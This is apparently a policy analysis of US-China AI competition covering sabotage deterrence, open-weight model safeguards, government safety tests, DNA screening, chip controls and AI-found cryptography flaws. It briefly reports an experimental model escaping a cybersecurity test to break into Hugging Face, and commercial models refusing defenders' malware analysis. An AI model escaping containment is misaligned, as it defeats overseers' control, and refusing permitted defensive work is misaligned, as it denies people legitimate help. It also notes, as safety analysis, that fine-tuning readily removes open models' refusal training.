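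Wildeford and Delaney expect that developers could protect their work from sabotage by spreading it over many sites or moving it underground, and could rebuild what they lost. MIRI adds that a laboratory can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games that Abecassis had seen, sabotage slowed both countries' projects but never stopped them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily, and that protecting them would take time that a laboratory needs for the race. This is probably true for now, but it is a weaker argument in the long term, because the threat of sabotage gives laboratories a reason to start protecting their data centres.

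Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a country threatened with sabotage may as well continue its project, because it would lose about as much by halting. Better spying would not remove this objection. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that some countries might race anyway, but say the threat would still slow them down and push them towards less risky methods.

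The critics are more convincing on whether MAIM would be stable. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), it would be stable only if each side had enough visibility into the other's AI development and enough ability to sabotage it. At present, neither side can be sure it has enough visibility. But Hendrycks and Khoja are right that many of the dangers would exist without their proposal, because a frightened government can try sabotage whether or not anyone has written a strategy for it.

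Several critics propose reducing the fear instead of organising the threats. MIRI wants much earlier limits, on chip production and large concentrations of computing power, where violations are easier to see. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to prepare to withstand a rival's new AI capabilities. If a country can survive its rival's breakthrough, its q falls less, and it has less reason to attack. A more speculative idea is to train the leading country's AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but this would reassure the rival only if it believed that nobody could retrain the AI.

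### How likely a US-China war is

There is no good statistical basis for estimating the chance of a war between two nuclear-armed superpowers, so the available estimates rely on forecasters' judgement. In the summer of 2022, users of Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, put the chance of a US-China war by 2035 at 16%, or a little over 1% a year. They also gave a 53% chance that clashes between the two countries would kill more than 100 people before 2050. One naval battle could kill that many, and most definitions of a war require far more deaths.

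Such figures are easy to misuse. One report from that year first gave a 50% chance of a US-China war by 2050, but the question it cited covered war between any two of the world's ten biggest military spenders. Clare's estimate of a 35% chance of a serious great-power conflict by 2100 covers India and Russia as well as China and the United States.

The Metaculus forecasts also barely moved in the weeks before Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, which suggests that forecasters were not following events closely or did not think the visit mattered. The forecasts predate ChatGPT, so they can reflect little fear of a race to superintelligence. They also don't distinguish a war over AI from a war over Taiwan for older reasons. If the chance of any US-China war is around 1% a year, AI probably adds a good deal less than that today. Its contribution could rise quickly if leaders on either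 side came to believe that a rival's breakthrough was near and that they could still stop it.

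## How uneven safeguards leave openings for terrorists and criminals

The United States and China could stay at peace and still expose each other to criminals and terrorists whom neither controls. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack, or a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen, can choose among the world's AI models and will prefer one that does not refuse. How well one country's safeguards work therefore depends on which models the other country's developers offer.

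### How separate protections combine

In a 1983 article on public goods, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways that separate efforts combine into a protection everybody shares.

- *Total effort.* Protection is the sum of what everyone does. If ten countries each cut their pollution, the air improves by the total of the ten cuts.
- *Best effort.* Only the largest contribution counts. Hirshleifer's example was a ring of missile batteries firing at a single incoming warhead, where one hit saves the city.
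- *Weakest link.* Only the smallest contribution counts. Hirshleifer imagined a low, round island on which each citizen owns a slice and builds the sea wall along its edge. The sea comes in over the lowest wall and floods everyone.

If one country contributes 9 and another 2, protection is 11 under total effort, 9 under best effort and 2 under the weakest link. If the first country raises its contribution to 10, protection rises by one under total effort and best effort but stays at 2 under the weakest link.

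Misuse by a determined attacker depends mostly on the least protected model that is capable enough to help, so strict safeguards in one country mainly delay it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American and a Chinese model both have a dangerous capability of 100. The American company's safeguards block 95% of it, which leaves an attacker with 5. Anyone can download the Chinese model and strip out its safeguards, which leaves all 100. The attacker uses the Chinese model, so raising the American figure from 95% to 99% makes no difference to this attacker. If the Chinese model's capability were only 60, American safeguards would keep the remaining 40 out of reach, but only until somebody published a stronger model.

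Other kinds of misuse fit the other two patterns. Many petty criminals use whichever chatbot they already have and give up when it refuses, so each protected product reduces total misuse. Repairing software depends more on the best single effort, because one laboratory can find a flaw and everyone who installs the repair benefits. But the people most likely to cause a catastrophe are also the most likely to look for the model with the weakest safeguards.

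Hirshleifer found that free riding is less of a problem when protection depends on the weakest link than when it depends on total effort. If several owners build walls against a flood, nobody gains from building above the lowest wall, but each has good reason to match the others, much as in a stag hunt. This is encouraging for coordination on AI misuse if both countries fear misuse about equally and give up about as much to prevent it. Those conditions may not hold, because Chinese developers gain a lot from publishing their models.

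### Why a published model's safeguards do not last

Once a company has published a model's weights, it can no longer patch the model, watch for abuse or close accounts. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, admit that a little further training can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Only one team needs the skill to do this, since it can share the altered model with everybody else. The framework was written jointly by Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise whose contributors include Brian Tse, who gave the 2019 talk. Z.ai publishes open-weight models, so it has little commercial reason to exaggerate this weakness.

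The most durable defence Tse and colleagues describe is leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In recent studies, models trained this way resisted tampering much better than models patched after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But a user can still supply the missing information, and researchers do not yet know which material produces which ability. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

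They also recommend judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond what people can already get elsewhere. This makes sense for a single release, but over a series of releases, each developer can cite the previous developer's model as proof that little has changed. The framework warns that small increases in risk can add up.

### What comparative tests have found

CAISI, the American government's testing centre, published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July, three weeks after the model's release. The testers downloaded the weights and ran the model on their own cloud servers. They judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall capabilities similar to those of an American model from six months earlier. In cyber tasks it was about four months behind. They tested the American models with the companies' outer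 safeguards switched off.

| Model | Developing attacks from known browser flaws | Solving difficult hacking challenges |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |

For the safeguard tests, CAISI switched the American companies' usual protections back on. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused during ten longer tasks that involved developing an attack. It answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. In one security test, none of the publicly known attacks hijacked it through emails, calendar entries or documents.

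GLM-5.2 did worse in tests by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. It refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. The two sets of results are compatible if GLM-5.2 recognises harmful requests only when the user states a harmful purpose. The model still had its original safeguards in both tests, so an attacker who removed them would meet even less resistance.

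UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 later in July. It scored 32% on the browser flaws, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 in that round, and on average got six steps further in the simulated network attack. Like GLM-5.2's, its safeguards did not stop it.

Western governments have a motive to find fault with Chinese models, but Chinese testers have also found weaknesses in them. Concordia AI runs a platform that compares models from leading developers worldwide. In the platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for safeguards, and a fifth of all models scored below 60. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse had improved by the first quarter of 2026, while safety from loss of control had stagnated. In August Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had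 risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. A model can become more dangerous even as it gets better at refusing harmful requests, if its abilities grow faster.

Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's first risk report, in 2025, covered seven areas, including biological and chemical weapons. The lab could not rule out that most models had passed an early-warning line in that area. The February 2026 edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, covers five areas but not biology, so it offers no new check on CAISI's biology results.

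Governments have also tested Chinese models less than American ones. A former State Department official complains in Just Security that Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get its own assessment from Britain's AI Security Institute, which was founded in 2023. The same official saw CAISI test DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results then "languished" inside the government. For much of this period, American officials had poor information about the models with the weakest safeguards, which was partly their own fault.

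### How much an attacker could do with these models

A model that is willing to help an attacker is dangerous only if it is capable enough to be useful. The two best American models completed the network attack in six and seven of their ten attempts, compared with one for Kimi K3. The simulated network was also easier to attack than most real ones, because it had a deliberate way in, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone has given it initial access. This ability is useful to criminals, but it is far from an existential threat.

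Computing power is another limit. A senior engineer at Zhipu (Z.ai) told Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, that publishing the weights changes little because most people cannot run the largest models at a threatening scale. The engineer said the United States can, but already has stronger models of its own. Tse and colleagues partly agree, and expect the risk from the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. The engineer's argument is weaker for organised crime than for amateurs, because a gang with money could rent cloud servers similar to those CAISI used to run GLM-5.2. The limit therefore depends partly on how carefully cloud companies check their customers.

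Closed models' lead over open ones, which gives defenders time to prepare, is also shrinking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found recent open models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Clark (2026) adds in *Import AI 465* that GLM-5.2 was closest to an American model released 4.3 months earlier on 70 tests of narrow cyber skills, but was nearly seven months behind on long attacks that combine many skills. By October, a DeepSeek model ranked second overall and first among open models in a cybersecurity ranking by the firm Artificial Analysis, Park Jong-jin (2026) reported in South Korea's Electronic Times. If open models catch up while their safeguards remain removable, training Chinese models to refuse more harmful requests will not keep the new abilities from a determined attacker.

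### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Misuse of AI could come closest to an existential catastrophe in biology, because a pathogen can spread far beyond where someone releases it. A model's advice is not enough to make one, since the attacker also needs equipment, laboratory skill and usually genetic material, which many companies make to order and send by post. CAISI measured whether models answered sensitive biological questions and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were right, so a high score on its test is weak evidence that a model could guide an amateur to a working weapon.

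Companies that sell synthetic DNA can stop some attackers by comparing each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is and why they want it. Tse and colleagues count mandatory screening as part of a society's resilience, which affects how capable a model can be before its release becomes too risky. Good screening in Shanghai could thus make an open model from California less dangerous, and vice versa.

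At the end of 2025 much of this screening was voluntary:

| Place | Rules at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| United States | A 2024 policy told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement. Private buyers were outside the policy. |
| European Union | In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would oblige sellers to screen. |
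| China | The 2021 biosecurity law controls purchases of certain sensitive equipment and biological agents, but does not specifically require DNA sellers to screen orders. |

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen orders, includes large American and Chinese companies. It has estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's capacity. A buyer whom a careful company turns away can still look for a seller among the companies with the other 20%, in any country. Screening also takes time and money, so a company that does it thoroughly may lose honest customers to one that does not. That gives each government a reason to wait for the others before making screening compulsory.

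Screening can fail even when suppliers have promised to do it. In an FBI-approved test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent orders connected with the 1918 influenza virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 filled them. Weak screening is therefore common, and a law in one country would leave many suppliers elsewhere unaffected.

Governments can close the gap in DNA screening more easily than the gap in AI safeguards. A seller stops filling dangerous orders once it starts screening, and a country can require proof of screening for the DNA it imports. No one can impose similar controls on model weights that are already on thousands of computers.

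### Mythos and the shared interest in stopping misuse

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments both said they had a common interest in preventing the misuse of AI by non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. This is the easiest AI danger for them to discuss, because neither government wants a gang to be able to shut down its banks, and neither gives up a military advantage by saying so. Their economies also depend on each other. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang, who argue that a cyberattack that stopped much of China's manufacturing would have global effects like those of the COVID pandemic.

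Anthropic at first gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Singer writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that AI could be used for large-scale attacks on American banks.

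In Hirshleifer's terms, the restricted release was an attempt to provide a best-effort defence before the weakest link gave way. Chosen defenders could use Mythos to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable. But Singer expected Chinese models to reach similar capabilities soon. With open models four to seven months behind, defenders would have about that long, and a repair protects only those who install it. One American company's caution could therefore only postpone the problem, which is a good argument for talking to China, where the next such model might appear.

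MacCarthy and Schonander write that Mythos was apparently a "gamechanger" for the Trump administration, which had begun to consider government reviews of new models before release. They and several other commentators cited Mythos in arguing that AI should be on the agenda of the Beijing summit in May, after which the two governments announced a new dialogue. It is unclear how much Mythos contributed to that decision, since many of the people who cited it already wanted talks. The administration's new interest in reviewing American models is better evidence of Mythos's influence, because the administration had previously resisted such rules.

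China had changed as well. Singer points to the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's tests for extreme risks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found their results similar to his own company's. MacCarthy and Schonander mention updated guidance in which a Chinese technical committee realistically described the weaknesses of Chinese models in public. In 2024, by contrast, the American delegation had wanted to discuss extreme risks with technical experts, but China had sent diplomats who wanted to discuss export controls.

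Agreeing that misuse is bad does not settle whether companies should restrict access to their strongest models. American companies already do, so a common standard requiring it would change little for them, but it could force Chinese companies to delay or stop publishing their best models.

### Chinese and Western open-weight models

Western open-weight models give terrorists and criminals the same opening as Chinese ones. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) observes that the EU, China and the US all promote open models. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that the risks of Chinese models were growing with their capabilities, and recommended building an American alternative. Such a model might protect American users from hidden flaws or Chinese influence, but if it were equally capable and open, a terrorist could use it just as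 easily.

The objection is correct, so the two countries would need to agree on rules that apply no matter who made the model. The greatest risk of misuse comes from the most capable model that people can download and alter. In 2026 that model has usually been Chinese, so a purely American rule would miss it, but a rule that applied only to China would leave the same gap as soon as a Western company published a more capable one.

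Restricting open models would also hinder defenders. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hall (2026), in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, reports that commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face investigated the attack with a Chinese open-weight model. A high refusal rate is therefore an imperfect measure of safety. The weakest-link argument can also be used against safeguards in one country alone. Hall quotes the computer scientist Ion Stoica, who doubts that restricting American developers would stop malicious people from getting similar capabilities elsewhere.

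Beijing has strong reasons to keep models open. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Open models let developers around the world contribute improvements, and help Chinese chipmakers adapt their products. They also let Chinese banks, ministries and military units run AI offline, without a supplier who could cut them off. Tech Policy Press notes that Chinese officials evidently did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

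China may restrict only its more advanced models. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal by Chen Bing of Nankai University for three levels of control: registration for basic models, security reviews and export controls for the most advanced, and little or no publication for technology that affects national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban the publication of any model that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. The Ministry of Commerce has discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. China had introduced new export controls on AI by late October, but Concordia AI did not expect them to end open-weight releases.

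The US government would have trouble enforcing its side of an agreement. Cheung and Wang find that it has no legal tool for controlling published model weights. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the government withdrew the rule before it took effect.

Z.ai has tried a compromise with GLM-5.3. Citing the risk of misuse, the company first gave the model to vetted security partners, then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Anthropic handled Mythos similarly, except that publishing weights is irreversible. The delay still has some value because defenders can use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers can download it. They would gain more if the vetted partners included organisations in both China and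 the United States, since companies in the two countries use much of the same software.

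## How restrictions on chips, research and people affect shared safety

Giving defenders in both the United States and China early access to a dangerous model would mean sharing technology and information that both governments increasingly keep from crossing their borders. The United States restricts sales of chips, China restricts sales of metals used in electronics and weapons, and both make it harder for researchers to travel. Their reasons are mostly military and commercial, but the restrictions also affect who hears about an AI danger and how soon.

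### Buying chips and renting them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. It scores chips mainly by multiplying the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, by the length of each operation in bits. Since 2023, chips that score 4,800 or more have needed a licence for export to China. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. Chinese companies could buy it in 2026 only because the Trump administration had agreed to consider licences for it case by case.

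Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China at first. By July the US had licensed more Chinese buyers, but deliveries were still negligible, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). The head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Beijing licensed imports case by case and let the first chips through to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth in one quarter and then stopped shipping, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*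 (2026).

A company that cannot import a chip can still rent one in Malaysia or Singapore over the internet. BIS restricted this with a rule that took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they are in a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. Sellers also need a licence to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company.

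The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the official announcement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). This is unusual, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations quoted by Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in September, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, so the same department asked China for warnings and tightened the controls on it within two months.

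### China's controls on metals

China refines over 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Since April 2025, it has required exporters to get a licence for each sale of seven of these metals, including the dysprosium and terbium used in high-performance magnets, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In October 2025, Beijing added five more metals to the list and claimed control over foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with foreign chips that depend on American technology.

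Beijing suspended the October measures after trade talks, and in November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January. It has also paused its general ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January. The ban on sales to American military users remains, according to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

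### The dispute over distillation

American companies accuse Chinese companies of making up for scarce chips through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This takes far less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch, and it doesn't require the stronger model's weights. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported.

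Reuters reported in November that, in talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. Developers everywhere do distil their own large models into smaller ones, and the practice is not in itself illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models, and anyone who uses fraudulent accounts to do so probably knows it is forbidden.

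An American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the gap widened in 2027 after a crackdown on distillation, that would not show which view was right, because the worsening chip shortage could also have caused it.

A model distilled from an American one may acquire a dangerous ability without the original's safeguards, so American companies have a good reason to prevent copying. But if they hide their models' reasoning and block Chinese accounts to do so, they also make the models harder for safety researchers in China to study. Concordia AI, for example, needed access to Claude and GPT to compare their safeguards with those of Chinese models.

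### What the controls have done so far

Supporters of the chip controls argue that the controls preserve an American lead because advanced AI requires huge numbers of advanced chips. They also argue that China's need for chips gives it a reason to bargain. Critics answer that the controls remove interests the two countries shared and push China to build its own supply. They add that Chinese officials now hear American appeals to shared safety as another way of holding China back.

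There is good evidence that access to advanced chips matters. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". It is harder to show that export controls have preserved America's lead, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them. Washington introduced the controls in October 2022, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Some restricted chips also reach China despite the controls. At the Chinese Foreign Ministry's press conference on December 3, 2026, a reporter cited an American lawmaker as saying that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had acknowledged that some chips were diverted to China.

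Both China and the United States can use export restrictions to get the other to negotiate. After China announced its October 2025 measures, Washington suspended a rule that would have extended its own restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Each government obtained relief from the other's controls, but no promise about AI safety. Bessent's September 2026 talks on incident alerts left out chip controls, so there is no public sign that Washington has used them to obtain safety commitments from Beijing. The remote-access rule has not ended the truce, since Beijing extended its pause on gallium and germanium restrictions nine days after the rule was announced. But both pauses last only two months, so Beijing could still respond in January.

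The critics are right that China is building its own chip supply. James reports that Chinese chips now dominate the home market. Beijing's caution over the H200 suggests that it would continue this policy even if Washington allowed more sales, and its plans for self-sufficiency go back to at least 2015, well before the chip controls. But the controls have probably strengthened the policy, because a company that has lost its supplier once has reason to fear losing it again. The newest rules also give Chinese companies more reason to use domestic chips. In August Beijing kept most of the H200s abroad, and in November Washington made it harder for Chinese companies to use chips abroad.

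Restrictions on chips harm safety in ways that neither government seems to have intended. The owner of a Malaysian data centre that rents out computing power knows who its large customers are and how much they use. If those customers move to Chinese chips in Chinese data centres, outsiders will know less about what they are training. A shortage of chips may also reduce safety testing, because a laboratory without enough chips to train its next model will be reluctant to set many aside for safety experiments.

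The evidence that export controls discredit safety talks is mixed. In 2024, Chinese diplomats wanted to discuss the controls when the Americans had come to discuss extreme risks. On 4 December 2026, a foreign ministry spokesman condemned the abuse of export controls and the building of a "technological iron curtain", according to China Military Online's transcript of the briefing (2026). Yet Beijing had agreed to the incident channel less than three months earlier, while the main chip controls were in force. So controls may damage the talks, but they have not prevented the least demanding kind of coordination. A deal that required China to slow its AI development would be harder to reach, because China would have to accept a disadvantage from a government that is already trying to impose one.

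### Researchers and joint papers

Governments restrict people as well as goods. A 2020 proclamation by President Trump, which President Biden kept, bars entry to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, but by August Trump was saying he would welcome 600,000 of them. Such shifts make it hard for Chinese students to plan where to do a doctorate. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had also told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States.

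The US and China have also narrowed their main science agreement, which dates from 1979. When they renewed it for five years in December 2024, they limited it to basic research between government agencies and left out critical and emerging technologies, including AI. The new text adds protections for researchers and requires both sides to share data. Government institutes that want to test an AI model together cannot rely on the agreement, though it does not stop professors in the two countries from writing papers together.

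Joint research has held up despite these measures. According to Stanford University's AI Index, the number of AI papers with both American and Chinese authors roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, though it grew by only 2.1% in 2021. Wired later counted such papers at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, and found 134 out of 4,497 (3.0%) in 2024 and 141 out of 5,290 (2.7%) in 2025. That looks like stagnation, and a change this small over one year may be due to chance.

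Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory counted about 30,000 articles on AI safety between 2017 and 2022, roughly 2% of all AI research. About 40% had American authors and 12% had Chinese authors, but these shares do not measure how often the two groups wrote together. Researchers can also learn from each other without co-authoring, since anyone can read a published paper. Co-authorship matters more for sharing unpublished problems, which people tend to mention first to colleagues they know.

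Data on where AI researchers work suggest that the Chinese and American research communities are gradually separating. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that among researchers who wrote the top fifth of NeurIPS papers, the share working in the United States fell from 59% to 42% between 2019 and 2022, while the share in China rose from 11% to 28%. This happened mainly because China trained and kept more of its own researchers, and much less because those in America went home. Of 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, the Carnegie Endowment found that 87 were still at one in 2025. At DeepSeek, a study from Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers had never studied or worked outside China. They can read American research as easily as anyone, but they are less likely to have a friend at an American laboratory who might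 mention a test that went wrong.

### What is lost when a warning does not travel

Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory train their models in a similar way, and both models have the same hidden fault. Each laboratory has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of finding it in any given month. If they tell each other what they find, there is a 19% chance (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) each month that both learn of the fault, so on average they know after 5.3 months. If they don't, the slower laboratory takes 14.7 months on average to find it, and so runs a faulty system for an average of more than nine months after the other has found the fault.

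The sender of a warning like this loses little if the fault endangers only whoever has it. Deciding whether to warn is harder when a rival could use the same information to attack, as with the discoveries that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026. While testing unreleased models, the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI, the weaknesses do not immediately threaten the public. They do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

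| When | Who learned | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| "Recent months" | Anthropic and OpenAI | The weaknesses and how to find them |
| Soon afterwards | US government | The weaknesses |
| By early December | Britain's cybersecurity agency | Enough to confirm that the discovery was new and valid |
| 2 December | Everyone | AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use |
| 5 December | Everyone | Which companies, and that the weaknesses were mathematical |

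On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, urged the operators of sensitive government networks to switch to post-quantum cryptography faster. Eight American technology companies supported the call within hours, according to *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* (Segal, 2026). The Record reported that Washington had briefed the British agency, and the British prime minister's office publicly backed the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). The companies have not named the algorithms or published their methods.

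It is not publicly known whether Washington privately warned Beijing. The joint statement alludes to China only in the remark that "American labs are not the only research labs". Chinese officials could at least read the public warning, which the state broadcaster CGTN covered in *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* (2026). The incident channel might not have applied anyway, because it is meant for warnings about malfunctions, misuse and loss of control, and here the models did what their testers had asked.

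Anthropic handled another discovery that week differently. On 30 November it announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and it published papers on the mathematics. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. A researcher in Beijing could therefore study this attack in full, but got only a general warning about the other discovery, which was dangerous.

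That is a defensible compromise, because "replace your old encryption" is useful advice in any country and helps an attacker much less than a description of the flaw would. But Chinese organisations may find it harder to follow, because China has not yet chosen its own post-quantum standards. In September it published 119 proposals for researchers worldwide to test. A team from universities in Finland and China has since compiled 556 security findings and credited Chinese AI models with helping to make 63 of them, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). These flaws were in experimental designs, so they are weak evidence that Chinese models could find what the American ones found. They do show that researchers can easily share warnings across borders when a government has asked for them and nobody yet depends on the flawed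 system.

Keeping the methods secret gains time, but perhaps not much. Two companies found such weaknesses within months of each other, and the best Chinese models are less than a year behind. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) compared the NSA's pressure on the laboratories to a secret regulatory regime, and Reuters reported that the laboratories had paused their cryptography research. The NSA replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). If American research does slow, a Chinese laboratory is more likely to make the next such discovery, and Beijing would have the same reasons as Washington to want its own security services told first.

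The SARS epidemic, which killed 774 people, shows the harm that can result when domestic authorities learn of a danger first and other countries learn of it later. The first known patient fell ill in the Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. In January 2003 a team of experts sent the provincial health bureau a report on the new pneumonia, but they marked it "top secret", and for three days no official with the authority to open it was available, according to the political scientist Yanzhong Huang. The bureau then sent a bulletin to hospitals in the province, just as many staff were leaving for the New Year holiday. China did not officially report the outbreak to the World Health Organization until 11 February. Ten days later an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a hotel in Hong Kong, where other guests caught the disease and carried it to Toronto, Singapore and Hanoi.

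A hospital in Hong Kong could have used the January report to protect its staff, and the report had no use as a weapon. In that respect it was more like a warning about a faulty training method than one about a broken cipher, which an attacker could exploit. Secrecy did harm even inside Guangdong, which suggests that a government that hides a danger from its rivals may also be slow to warn its own people. The International Health Regulations, rewritten after SARS, require governments to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of identifying a potential international emergency. This duty is hard to enforce, but the organisation can also act on unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm them. No international body has a similar right to ask the US or Chinese government what its country's laboratories have discovered using AI models.

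## What the governments have agreed, from 2023 to the Shenzhen summit

Since 2023, the American and Chinese governments have signed an international declaration on AI risk, promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, and agreed to set up a regular dialogue and the incident channel. But nothing they have published obliges either government to tell the other about a dangerous AI discovery or accident. Most of the record consists of readouts, in which each government publishes its own summary of a meeting. Readouts of the same meeting often differ, and what one government presents as an agreement may be only a wish in the other's account, or missing from it.

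The last column of this table shows where each result falls on the ladder of coordination, from exchanging warnings (1) to a verified agreement (5). An agreement to hold talks has no number because neither side has given anything up yet.

| Date | Place | Result on AI | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | Declaration describing the risks | None |
| 15 November 2023 | Woodside | Agreement to hold talks | None |
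| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | One exchange of views | 2, barely |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | 3 |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Agreement to hold new talks | None |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Washington | Dialogue and incident channel | 1, and 2 if the dialogue covers test methods |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Human involvement in major military action, according to the Americans | 3, if China confirms it |

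### Bletchley Park and Woodside

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China over the objections of some in his own party, and China sent a vice-minister of science and technology. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. The signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to keep meeting but committed to no other specific action.

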